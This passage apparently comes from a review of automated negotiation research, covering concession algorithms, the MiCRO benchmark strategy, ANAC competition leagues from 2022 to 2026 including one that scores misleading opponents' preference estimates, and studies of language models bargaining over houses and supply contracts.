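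The lemma determines the order of the offers, but the agent still has to choose which ones to include. Their Greedy Concession Algorithm starts with the offer that has the highest expected utility on its own. It then repeatedly adds the offer that most raises the expected utility of the whole sequence, placing it according to its value to the agent. In the example, the algorithm selects the safe offer first but places it last. The algorithm stops when the deadline allows no more offers or when another round would reduce utility by more than the extra offer adds. The resulting sequence is optimal as long as each extra round reduces utility by at least as much as the one before.

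In one domain from the 2010 tournament, a maker of bicycle parts and a bicycle manufacturer negotiate over 180 possible deals. An agent with ten offers could send about 3 × 10²² different sequences, but the greedy algorithm examines only 1,755 additions to its list. For n deals and no deadline, its running time grows with n² log n.

The method can also find trades between issues. Baarslag and colleagues assume that the chance of acceptance equals the opponent's utility, which the agent would have to estimate. The expected utility of a single offer is then the Nash product, so the algorithm first selects the deal with the largest product. If one deal is better than another for both sides, the algorithm selects the better one first. In the bicycle domain, the ninth deal it selected was worth 0.58 to the agent and 0.78 to the opponent, even though 46 other deals were worth more to the agent.

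In tests, the algorithm faced an opponent that randomly chose which deals it would accept before each negotiation, including each deal with a probability equal to its utility. With 15 rounds in a domain of 1,600 deals, the algorithm had an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for three tournament winners and a linear agent. In a domain of 27 deals, it scored 0.88, and one rival did equally well. The algorithm's lead was larger when deadlines were short.

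These results are weak evidence of how the method would perform against a real opponent. Only the greedy agent used the true acceptance probabilities, so its win was to be expected, as the researchers note. The test opponent also drew each answer independently, so it could refuse a good deal and accept a worse one. A negotiator with consistent preferences would not do that, and its rejections would reveal more.

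### A backup plan justifies riskier offers

The calculations for the three offers assume that failure is worth 0. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) allows for a higher reservation value. Suppose the buyer has another supplier whose deal is worth 0.3:

| Sequence of offers | Expected utility, no backup | Expected utility, backup worth 0.3 | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.545 | 95% |
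| 0.9, then 0.4 | 0.468 | 0.492 | 92% |
| 0.9, then 0.7 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 60% |

With a backup worth 0.3, the buyer should drop the safe offer and start with the most ambitious one. The switch happens once the reservation value exceeds 0.2. The agreement rate falls from 95% to 60%, but the buyer is better off on average. If the buyer used its reservation value only to rule out bad deals, it would still send the offer worth 0.4, because that is above 0.3.

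The paper's algorithm, MIA-RVelous, is also greedy. It finds the best sequence in time that grows with n²D, where n is the number of deals and D is the number of rounds. For 180 deals and ten rounds, that is about 324,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. The paper reports no tests. In a simple case like this one, subtracting the reservation value from every utility and then applying the 2015 algorithm gives the same answer.

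When the reservation value falls over time, Williams's agent ends the negotiation as soon as that value, discounted to the present, exceeds the discounted value of the best deal it expects later. For example, if all outcomes lose half their value by the deadline and the reservation value starts at 0.5, ending the negotiation a fifth of the way through is worth 0.44. If the best deal the agent expects is worth 0.6 before discounting and would come seven-tenths of the way through, its discounted value is 0.37, so the agent should leave.

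The backup is often another ongoing negotiation. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) proves, under some regularity conditions, that a buyer should set a lower price cap for each seller as it negotiates with more of them at once. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the buyer, each seller's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer pays its cap to one seller that accepts. The best cap is 0.50 with one seller, 0.42 with two and 0.30 with five. Each seller becomes less likely to accept, but the chance that at least one does rises from 50% to 67% to 83%. This calculation leaves out the cost of running extra negotiations.

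### Learning when to concede

A reinforcement learning agent learns from practice negotiations, so the designer does not have to write down a forecast or a list of probabilities. The agent observes a state, such as the time left and the recent offers, and chooses an action, such as making a new offer or accepting. It later receives a reward, usually based on the utility of the deal, and over many negotiations it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards.

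Chang used separate networks for making offers and for accepting them. Both were actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good the results are likely to be. Deadlines make learning hard because waiting one more round often improves the result, but waiting too long loses everything. The agent also has to try unusual offers without making too many bad ones. Chang found that a Cauchy distribution suited this because it produces mostly offers near the current best guess and an occasional one far away.

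Against time-dependent agents and a simple behaviour-dependent one, the networks reached up to 80% efficiency in deciding when to accept and up to 90% in making offers. With more complex behaviour-dependent opponents, including tit-for-tat, they learned to cooperate and reached fairer deals, sometimes by making threats that would have hurt them to carry out. In standard game theory, such threats are empty because a rational opponent would not believe them. Chang also trained networks against each other, and they learned to cooperate in a version of the game where agents could earn interest.

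Green and Plunkett (2022) trained agents on past transactions from eBay's Best Offer system, in which buyers propose a price below the listed one. Their agents came close to the highest utility a buyer could get, according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026).

An agent can also learn how fast to concede along an ordinary time-dependent curve. In the main league of ANAC 2025, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its utility depended on the combination of deals it reached. A job hunter, for example, talks to several employers about salary and office days but benefits only from the best offer. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399. SAC Agent followed a time-dependent curve,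 used reinforcement learning to choose the concession rate, and ignored any deals it might make later. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals and estimated the probability of each.

Researchers now apply reinforcement learning to language-model negotiators too. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers on contracts with 7 to 10 issues. The reward is the utility of the final deal, with penalties for failing to agree, replies the software cannot read, and long talks. The seller gets no reward for individual concessions, because rewarding them would build in an assumption about how it should concede.

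### When the opponent adapts too

Williams's agent assumes that the opponent's behaviour is fixed and chooses its best response to it. If the opponent does the same, each agent's forecast depends on concessions that the other may be about to change. Both agents can then concede more slowly, each forecasting that the other will improve its offers. The self-play results suggest that this need not be a serious problem. Two risk-neutral copies got 92% of the best possible score, more than any of the older agents got against themselves. Two risk-seeking copies got only 77%, partly because they conceded slowly in domains where delay greatly reduced the value of an agreement.

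Williams and colleagues also looked for stable mixtures of strategies in five-agent tournaments. In the largest domain with a discount, the available strategies were Agent K and the risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions of their own agent. The stable tournaments had one or two risk-neutral agents, and the rest were risk-seeking. The designer no longer sets β but still has to choose r, and the best r, like the best β, depends on the other agents.

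An opponent can also exploit the forecast by refusing to concede. The agent then expects no better offers and has a reason to settle, which may be why IAMhaggler2011 conceded almost completely to Hardliner. Frequent updates to the forecast help only if the opponent's recent behaviour reliably predicts what it will do next. Aydoğan and colleagues have announced a league that will reward agents for misleading their opponents as well as for the deals they reach, which would test this weakness directly.

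An agent needs acceptance probabilities to plan a sequence of bids, but it has no obvious source for them when it meets a new opponent. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) uses data from earlier negotiations to estimate whether a given opponent will accept a given bid, and the agent then sends the bid with the highest expected benefit. This requires records of similar negotiations, and the estimates can mislead the agent if opponents have since changed their strategies. *Predicting the Outcome of Ongoing Automated Negotiations* needs no past data because it forecasts the result from the bids received so far. An agent can use this forecast to guide its strategy, but early in the negotiation it has few bids to base the forecast on.

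In reinforcement learning, what a network learns depends on the opponents it trains against. If they all follow fixed concession curves, it learns to beat opponents that don't react to its offers. Training against tit-for-tat agents or copies of itself exposes it to opponents that do react, though a new opponent may react differently.

Some successful agents do not model their opponents in detail. In ANAC's 2025 supply-chain league, where agents run factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once, the winners of both tracks relied mainly on rules specific to that market. Agents using such rules had also beaten agents with complex opponent models the year before. The winner of the harder track set its minimum prices from its expected production and storage costs, which it could estimate without predicting other agents' behaviour.

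## MiCRO and the dispute over benchmarks, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, negotiating agents were using Gaussian processes, Bayesian learning, reinforcement learning and wavelet analysis to predict their opponents' behaviour. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, tested a strategy called MiCRO that uses none of these and has no parameters to set. MiCRO matched or beat the leading agents from four earlier competitions. He took this as evidence that the competition's usual test domains are too simple to show whether opponent modelling helps.

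### How MiCRO works

MiCRO stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. Before the talks, the agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. On each turn it compares m, the number of different offers it has made, with n, the number of different offers it has received:

- If m ≤ n, it proposes the next deal on its list.
- If m > n, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.
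- If the next deal is worth less than its reservation value, it also repeats an earlier offer.

MiCRO accepts any offer at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. This deal is the next one on its list when m ≤ n, and otherwise the last new deal it proposed.

Suppose the buyer and seller in the running example can choose among only six deals:

| Deal | Terms | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
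|---|---|---|---|
| A | p = 0, d = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | p = 0, d = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| C | p = 0, d = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | p = 0.5, d = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | p = 0.5, d = 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| F | p = 1, d = 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The buyer's list runs A, B, C, D, E, F and the seller's runs F, E, C, D, B, A. If both use MiCRO, they agree on the sixth turn:

| Turn | Agent | Different offers made (m) | Different offers received (n) | Action |
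|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 0 | 0 | Proposes A |
| 2 | Seller | 0 | 1 | Rejects A, proposes F |
| 3 | Buyer | 1 | 1 | Rejects F, proposes B |
| 4 | Seller | 1 | 2 | Rejects B, proposes E |
| 5 | Buyer | 2 | 2 | Rejects E, proposes C |
| 6 | Seller | 2 | 3 | Accepts C, the next deal on its own list |

Deal C has both the highest total and the largest Nash product. If the seller had only repeated F, the buyer would have offered A and B and then repeated them until time ran out. MiCRO never gets more than one new offer ahead of its opponent, and the deadline does not affect what it proposes.

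### Counting concessions instead of measuring them

MiCRO resembles tit-for-tat because it concedes only when the opponent does, but it ignores the size of the opponent's concession. When the seller moves from F to E, the buyer's utility from the seller's offer rises from 0 to 0.35. A tit-for-tat buyer that had just asked for A would match this by lowering its target from 1 to 0.65, and might then offer C. A MiCRO buyer makes the next offer on its list, which is worth 0.15 less to it.

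De Jonge ignores the size of concessions because an agent that measures its opponent's moves by its own utility can mistake a concession for a retreat. If the seller went from C to D, both sides would lose 0.2 in utility, but MiCRO would still count the move as a concession because D is a new offer.

The agent therefore needs only a complete ranking of the deals by its own preferences, without numerical utilities or an estimate of the opponent's weights. But it doesn't try to choose the issue on which a concession would help the opponent most. The buyer offered C because C came third on its list, and would have done so even if the seller had cared only about price. MiCRO finds good trades by working through every deal above a certain level, which is practical when sending an offer takes little time or computation.

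### Results against earlier winners

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top agents from each of four years, with three minutes per negotiation. The table gives average utility with and without the negotiations in which an agent faced a copy of itself:

| Opponents | Domains | MiCRO | Best rival | MiCRO, no self-play | Best rival, no self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | AgentLG, 0.66 | 0.663 | AgentLG, 0.66 |
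| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | MetaAgent, 0.65 | 0.66 | MetaAgent, 0.64 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | Beta One, 0.654 | 0.641 | Beta One, 0.636 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | AgentGG, 0.75 | 0.75 | AgentGG, 0.75 |

These results support the claim that an agent can do as well without an opponent model, but not the claim that MiCRO is much stronger than its rivals. Most of its lead came from self-play, where each copy scored between 0.745 and 0.790. The 2012 and 2013 comparisons are the fairest, because the later agents were designed for other tasks. The 2018 agents were designed for negotiations among three parties, and the 2019 agents for negotiations in which they had only partial information about their own preferences.

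MiCRO's advantage is clearer in the equilibrium analysis. De Jonge treated the scores as payoffs in a game where each of two owners picks an agent. In the 2012, 2013 and 2019 sets, the only equilibrium was for both to pick MiCRO. In the 2018 set, this was still an equilibrium, since each owner got 0.745 and would have got 0.686 by switching to Beta One. It was also an equilibrium for both to pick Beta One, but each then got only 0.708. In a third equilibrium, each owner picked MiCRO with a probability of 28% and Beta One otherwise, for an expected score of 0.702.

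De Jonge prefers this test to a tournament average, which gives weak opponents as much influence as strong ones. He argues that people would stop using a strategy once they knew it was weak. He also says that adapting to the opponent works best against fixed concession curves, while firmness works best when everyone else adapts, as when HardHeaded won in 2011.

### Why the usual domains suit MiCRO

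To explain the results, de Jonge compared the top k deals on each agent's list, raising k until the two selections had at least one deal in common. The shared deals form the balance set, and two MiCRO agents always agree on one of them if they have enough time and the deals beat their reservation values. In the six-deal example, the agents' top two deals don't overlap, but C is among the top three on both lists. The balance values are the lowest utilities to which MiCRO concedes on each side, here 0.7 for both.

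This limit holds against any consistent opponent. A consistent agent doesn't propose or accept a deal after rejecting a better one, unless it has first proposed the better one itself. It also doesn't reject a deal at least as good as one it has already proposed. De Jonge gives the example of a seller who asks for $100, gets an offer of $75 and then asks for $50. The seller should have asked for $75 first.

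Suppose the seller wants to push a MiCRO buyer below 0.7. The buyer will propose D only after it has received three different offers and has proposed C. The seller prefers only two deals to C, so its third offer must be C or a deal that is worse for the seller than C. The buyer accepts if the seller offers C, and a seller that rejects C and then offers something worse for itself isn't consistent.

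*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) cites de Jonge's 2024 proof that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that typically hold in the competition. In the example, a consistent seller facing MiCRO can't push the buyer below 0.7, and no deal worth at least 0.7 to the buyer is worth more than 0.7 to the seller. The seller gets 0.7 by using MiCRO too, so MiCRO is a best response to itself. The same argument works in any balanced domain, meaning one where some efficient deal ranks equally high on both lists.

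A balanced domain doesn't guarantee a fair result. Suppose the agents can also choose p = 0 with d = 0.25 or d = 0.75. The buyer now has four deals it prefers to C, while the seller still has two. Both agents rank the deal p = 0, d = 0.75 fourth, and two MiCRO agents settle on it. The buyer's utility rises from 0.70 to 0.775 and the seller's falls from 0.70 to 0.525, although C is still available. The buyer gains because it has more small concessions to make before it reaches C, and MiCRO treats a small concession the same as a large one.

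In the competition's domains, this effect is usually small. For the 35 domains of 2012 and 2013, De Jonge compared the balance values with the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of utilities. Both agents' balance values were within 0.1 of their Nash utilities in 29 domains, and within 0.05 in 20. He saw no obvious reason for the match. In these domains, an agent that works down its list ends up near the deal that a perfectly informed mediator might choose, so an opponent model can improve the result only slightly.

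He therefore criticises the tests, not opponent modelling, which he still considers essential to negotiation. He argues that researchers should review conclusions based only on the linear ANAC domains. For new work, he recommends harder tests, such as the nonlinear domains of 2014 or the board game Diplomacy, and says that anyone who still uses the linear domains should at least include MiCRO in the comparison.

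### Where MiCRO falls short

MiCRO can't take full advantage of a weak opponent. If a seller is willing to work down its whole list before the deadline, a buyer that only repeats A will eventually get A, worth 1. A MiCRO buyer answers each new offer with a new one of its own and settles for C. In the 2012 tests against The Negotiator Reloaded, CUHKAgent scored 0.77, AgentLG 0.757 and MiCRO 0.745.

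This weakness may explain why MiCRO did less well in its first live competition than in the equilibrium analysis. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that it finished ninth of 19 entrants in 2022, although later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium among them. It came second of 15 in 2023. An owner who expects their agent to meet many poorly designed opponents has good reason to care more about its tournament average than about equilibrium results.

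MiCRO can also need many offers to reach a deal. If price and delivery in the running example each have 100 possible values, there are 10,000 deals, and C is about 2,200 places down each list. With only 100 offers each, two MiCRO agents would still be asking for about 0.94 when time ran out. This is less of a problem in real-time negotiations between programs. In the largest domain de Jonge tested, with 390,625 deals, two copies of MiCRO always agreed within 80 seconds. But MiCRO has to rank every possible deal before it starts, which is impractical when there are billions of them.

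More seriously, an inconsistent opponent can win concessions by sending new offers it doesn't want. This example adds two deals to the original six. G (p = 1, d = 0.5) is worth 0.15 to the buyer and 0.65 to the seller, and H (p = 1, d = 0) is worth 0.3 to each. C is still the balance deal. The seller follows the sequence in the earlier table until the buyer proposes C, then rejects C and offers G. The buyer refuses G but counts it as a concession, so it proposes D. The seller then offers H, and the buyer refuses it and proposes E. The seller accepts E and gets 0.85 instead of 0.70, while the buyer gets 0.35.

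To do this safely, the seller has to know which deals the buyer will refuse. An opponent model can therefore be useful against MiCRO even in a balanced domain. The equilibrium tests would not have detected this unless one of the agents happened to use such decoys. De Jonge designed MiCRO as a benchmark for judging other strategies, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

### ChargingBoul and learning between negotiations

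In 2022, agents in ANAC's main league could learn from earlier negotiations with the same opponent. The Boulware-like agent ChargingBoul came second with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. With its initial β of 0.1, it still demands a utility of about 0.83 when 90% of the negotiation time has passed. It picks its offers at random from a band around its target utility, and the band widens over time.

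*ChargingBoul* describes how the agent uses two counts to classify its opponent after each negotiation. For the first count, the agent splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, it adds 1 to the count and repeats the test on that half alone. A count of 5 or more means that the opponent made most of its new offers at the very end, and the agent classifies it as Boulware. For the second count, it repeats this procedure but compares the average value of the offers. An opponent that isn't Boulware is a Hardliner if the second count is 2 or less, and a Conceder otherwise.

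Against a Boulware opponent with a first count of c, the agent sets the concession parameter for the next negotiation to

β = 0.2 × 2^(5 − c)

so β is 0.2 for a count of 5 and 0.05 for a count of 7. It copies when the opponent concedes, whereas tit-for-tat copies how much. It also starts its late concessions when only a share of 0.5^c of the time is left, or about 3% for a count of 5. At that stage it may send back the best offer it has received, provided that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its own estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. The second condition limits how much a stubborn opponent can gain by waiting.

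ChargingBoul came first with 0.742 when the organisers reran the tournament after another team fixed a bug in its agent. It also came first when they removed every agent's learning between negotiations, even though the competition was meant to encourage such learning. It ranked lower against other opponents, finishing tenth with 0.62 in a later comparison by ANOTO's designers, whose agent uses reinforcement learning.

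### MiCRO with three negotiators

When three agents negotiate, each in turn can accept the latest offer or replace it with a new one, and a deal needs everyone's acceptance. A MiCRO agent has two opponents, which may have made different numbers of offers. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered comparing the agent's offer count with the highest, the average or the lowest of its opponents' counts.

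In negotiations with more than two agents, a MiCRO agent makes a new offer only when every opponent has made at least as many as it has. This rule uses the lowest of the opponents' counts. If it used the highest, two MiCRO agents facing a stubborn third would keep answering each other's new offers and could concede nearly everything to an agent that had offered nothing. Using the average has a similar weakness.

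This rule can cause a deadlock. Suppose agent 2 is one offer behind the others and agent 1 repeats an old offer on its turn. Agent 2 prefers that offer to its own next proposal, so it accepts instead of making a new offer. Agent 3 rejects the deal and repeats an old offer because agent 2 is still behind. This can happen again in every later round. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting each different offer that an agent proposes or accepts, since accepting a deal commits an agent as much as proposing it.

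They tested the new version in ten domains from 2015 against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions:

| Agent | Average utility | Utility per deal | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 93% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 0.796 | 0.881 | 90% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance. Neither the firmest agent, PonPoko, nor the one that agreed most often, Atlas3, had the highest average.

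The two equilibria were a group of three MiCRO agents, which got 0.837 each, and a group of three PonPoko agents, which got 0.746 each. An agent switching from PonPoko to MiCRO in the second group would have lost only 0.0025. A mixed group of one MiCRO, one PonPoko and one AgreeableAgent2018 was almost an equilibrium, because the only profitable switch, from PonPoko to MiCRO, gained just 0.0009. Differences this small are well within the measurement error, so the evidence that MiCRO is the stable choice is weaker with three agents than with two. The results still extend the criticism of the benchmarks, because an agent without an opponent model again kept up with former champions.

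### Several linked deals in 2025

The main league's 2025 task was harder to solve with a fixed list of deals because one agent (the centre) had to combine deals with several others. In one scenario, a buyer wants exactly ten units of a product and can buy them from several sellers. At the start, a deal for ten units is best, but once the buyer has agreed to take six from the first seller, it wants only four more. To rank the deals with any one seller properly, it has to consider what it has already bought and what it may still be able to buy.

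The number of combinations also grows quickly. If each of four sellers can agree to any of 20 deals or to none, there are 21⁴ possible results, or about 194,000. Aydoğan and colleagues report that running out of memory was the entrants' biggest problem. The entrants responded by sampling combinations, limiting how far ahead they searched or ignoring future deals.

Of the two joint winners, SAC Agent, which ignores future deals, scored 0.733 as the centre and 0.064 as one of the other agents. RUFL, which searches ahead, scored 0.714 and 0.084. Planning ahead therefore brought no clear advantage as the centre, where it should have mattered most. Rankings also changed between rounds. UfunATAgent was eleventh of the 12 finalists in the qualifying results listed in ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), but finished third in the final.

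The supply-chain league kept its 2024 rules, and progress slowed. From 2020 on, every finalist had outperformed the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the best agent on the simpler track was still the 2024 winner. ANAC also ran a pilot in which conference participants negotiated against software, then a full human-agent league in 2026. For 2027, ANAC (2026) plans a league in which an agent and a person team up against a third party.

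### Scoring deception in 2026

The main league's 2026 task rewarded agents for making their opponents' estimates of their preferences fail. Two agents bargained over several issues for a known number of rounds, and each also had to estimate the other's utility function. According to the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), agent A's score was

(u_A(o) − r_A) / (max u_A − r_A) + τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B)

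The first part measures the deal o. It is 0 at A's reservation value r_A and 1 at A's best possible deal. The second part divides one extra point between the agents. τ_A measures how accurately A estimated B's preferences, and τ_B how accurately B estimated A's:

τ_A = (1 + d) / 2

Here d is the Kendall rank correlation between A's estimate of B's utilities and the true values. It is 1 if the estimate puts every pair of deals in the right order, −1 if it reverses every pair, and around 0 for a random guess. An agent can therefore raise its share by modelling its opponent accurately or by misleading it. An agent that produces no estimate gets none of the extra point, so the original MiCRO would lose all of it to any opponent with a working model.

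The seller's decoys in the MiCRO example would also serve this purpose. If the seller keeps asking for p = 1 while lowering d from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, a buyer that counts unchanged issues will wrongly conclude that price matters more to the seller. Suppose the buyer estimates the seller's weights as 0.7 for price and 0.3 for delivery, the reverse of their true values. It then believes that both sides have the same priorities and that no trade between issues can help. To the buyer, the deal p = 2/7, d = 1 looks like an even split, worth 0.5 to each side, but it is worth 0.79 to the seller, who would have got 0.70 from C.

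The effect on the extra point is smaller. Across all combinations of price and delivery, the ranking under the reversed weights still has a correlation of about 0.51 with the true ranking, because the buyer knows that the seller wants a high price and a late date. This makes the buyer's τ about 0.76. If the seller's own estimate is perfect, the seller gets 0.57 of the point, compared with 0.50 if neither side is misled. To gain much more, the seller would have to mislead the buyer about which values it prefers on an issue as well as how much the issue matters.

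Misleading offers are risky because the opponent may accept one. The safest decoys are deals that the opponent will certainly refuse, and finding them requires a good model of the opponent. An agent can also reveal less by repeating its opening demand, but it may then end up without a deal. In that case, it would get 0 for the first part of the score but could still earn a share of the second.

The top scores in the 2026 season's regular tournaments were close. The closing leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), based on 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios, lists ChangAgent first with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 second with 5,092 and Snake third with 5,020. The official final is separate, and Snake is not on the list of agents cleared to compete in it. The organisers' default agent came last in the regular tournaments with 1,245. In March it had led a small practice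 tournament with 5,155, ahead of a Boulware agent with 4,686 and a linear one with 4,511, according to an earlier version of the league page, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026).

Simple time curves could still do well against a small field. *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) reports a five-agent practice run in May in which a plain Boulware agent came first with 5,075 points and the default agent came second with 4,862. The Boulware agent scored 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations and 10,000, the highest score recorded, in at least another quarter, while the default agent's scores varied much less.

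The leaderboard gives only a total score for each agent, so it doesn't show whether ChangAgent led because it misled its opponents, estimated their preferences well or reached better deals, or how much an agent gains by disguising its concessions. When both agents know that the scoring rule gives points for misleading offers, neither can safely assume that its opponent is conceding on the issue that opponent values least.

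## Language-model negotiators and concession formulas, 2025 and 2026

When a language model bargains from a written prompt, its owner states the limits and the goal in the prompt, and the model chooses each offer without a concession parameter β. To describe its concessions, researchers have to fit a curve to its offers afterwards or compare its results with those of people, an equilibrium or an agent whose concession rule they know.

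### Fitting a curve to a model's offers

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied four OpenAI models bargaining over the price of a house: o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the results with records of people bargaining over the same house.

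The 1998 curve bends in only one direction. Some negotiators start firm, give ground in the middle and become firm again, so Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x. The middle of the curve, d, serves as the agent's anchor, and its offers can range from b below that figure to b above it. The parameter c sets when the agent concedes, and a sets how abruptly. A little over half of the movement falls within 1.32/|a| turns, which leads to a rigidity index for a negotiation of T turns:

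CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

With a = 1 and six turns, the index is 0.78, so the agent makes most of its concessions in a short burst. An index near 0 would mean that it spreads them evenly.

| Negotiator | Median price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
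| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically split the $10,000 gain evenly. The model buyers stayed close to $225,000 and the model sellers lowered their prices to match, so with two of the models the buyer typically got the whole gain. The prices hardly changed when the agents could exchange only numbers.

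The rigidity index measures how evenly an agent spreads its concessions and ignores their size, so it can't show whether an agent concedes too much. Shah and colleagues call GPT-4.1-mini's buyer over-compliant because its index is almost 0, yet this buyer typically paid the lowest price the seller would accept. The talks lasted only five or six turns on average, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters.

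Further tests changed each side's bargaining position. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no hurry, while a weak one needed to sell during a recession. When the prompt also described the house and the local market, three of the four models reached the same median price with a weak seller as with a strong one. With o4-mini, the weak seller got more than the strong one, $235,000 against $226,300. The models therefore made little sensible use of time pressure or outside options. They may have fixated on $225,000 simply because the prompts in these tests gave the buyer that figure as its target.

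Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small models from one company. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school cases and 167 sessions between people at an elite business school, and found that the most capable language models performed at the level of MBA students.

### Delay and patience in a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured models against a game-theoretic equilibrium. A buyer and a seller have up to ten rounds to agree on an order quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. A unit costs $30 to make and retails for $60. The prompts tell both agents what share of a deal's value remains for each side after each round of delay, and this share can differ between the two sides.

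The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The middle tier was GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, and the baseline tier was three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Joint profit is shown as a share of the highest possible total, and the last column counts deals that lost money for at least one side.

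| | Agreement rate | Rounds | Joint profit | Joint profit after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The models almost always agreed and usually found a good contract, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium. The discounted figures show how much value the parties lose if each extra round makes a deal worth substantially less, but programs that exchange messages in seconds may lose very little.

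The opening offers help explain the delay. At these prices, the order that maximises joint profit equals average demand. Buyers who made the first offer asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, close to the best quantities. Sellers who went first proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the best quantities for high and low demand. An order of 60 would yield 83% of the possible joint profit if demand is high and 62% if it is low, so the agents still had to correct the quantity. In equilibrium, the seller opens with a contract that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that ends the negotiation in the second round.

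The models responded to impatience in the right direction but too weakly, so their results were closer to an even split than the equilibrium. If a deal keeps 40% of its value per round for the buyer and 90% for the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer 13% of the profit, but the model buyers got 40%. With the positions reversed, the equilibrium gives the buyer 91%, but the model buyers got 71%.

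In Liang and Xu's analysis, all the factors together explained 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total variation.

The company behind the model also mattered, but the analysis did not include it. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In matches between different flagship models, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% of the profit as buyer and 48% as seller. It typically claimed 82% to 92% of the profit in its first offer. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as seller.

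Holding out also brought a larger share of the profit when both models came from the same company. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the profit when it sold to GPT-5-mini, in talks that averaged 2.46 rounds. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it kept 48%, and the talks averaged 2.03 rounds.

### Firm offers and friendly language

Firm negotiators also did better in a larger price-only experiment. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a team based mainly at Yale ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, with every pairing played in both roles. The models sent binding offers through a software command and wrote messages separately, so the researchers never had to guess whether a price mentioned in conversation was an offer.

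The model with the largest share of the gain and the highest agreement rate opened far from its limit, then conceded enough to reach a deal. The model that conceded most readily got the smallest share and reached the fewest deals when it was the buyer.

The researchers attribute the better prices to the way successive offers sort opponents by the price they will accept. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, and the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $40 or $80. A buyer who opens at $80 always pays $80, while one who offers $40 first and then $80 pays $60 on average, provided a seller with the lower minimum accepts the first offer. This does not explain why the accommodating buyer also made fewer deals. With only five models, other differences between them could have contributed.

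The same team trained two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and 14B. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain but lowered their agreement rate. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the agreement rate but reversed part of the increase in their share. The reward was the same for a sensible refusal and a bad acceptance, so this training mostly taught the models to close deals.

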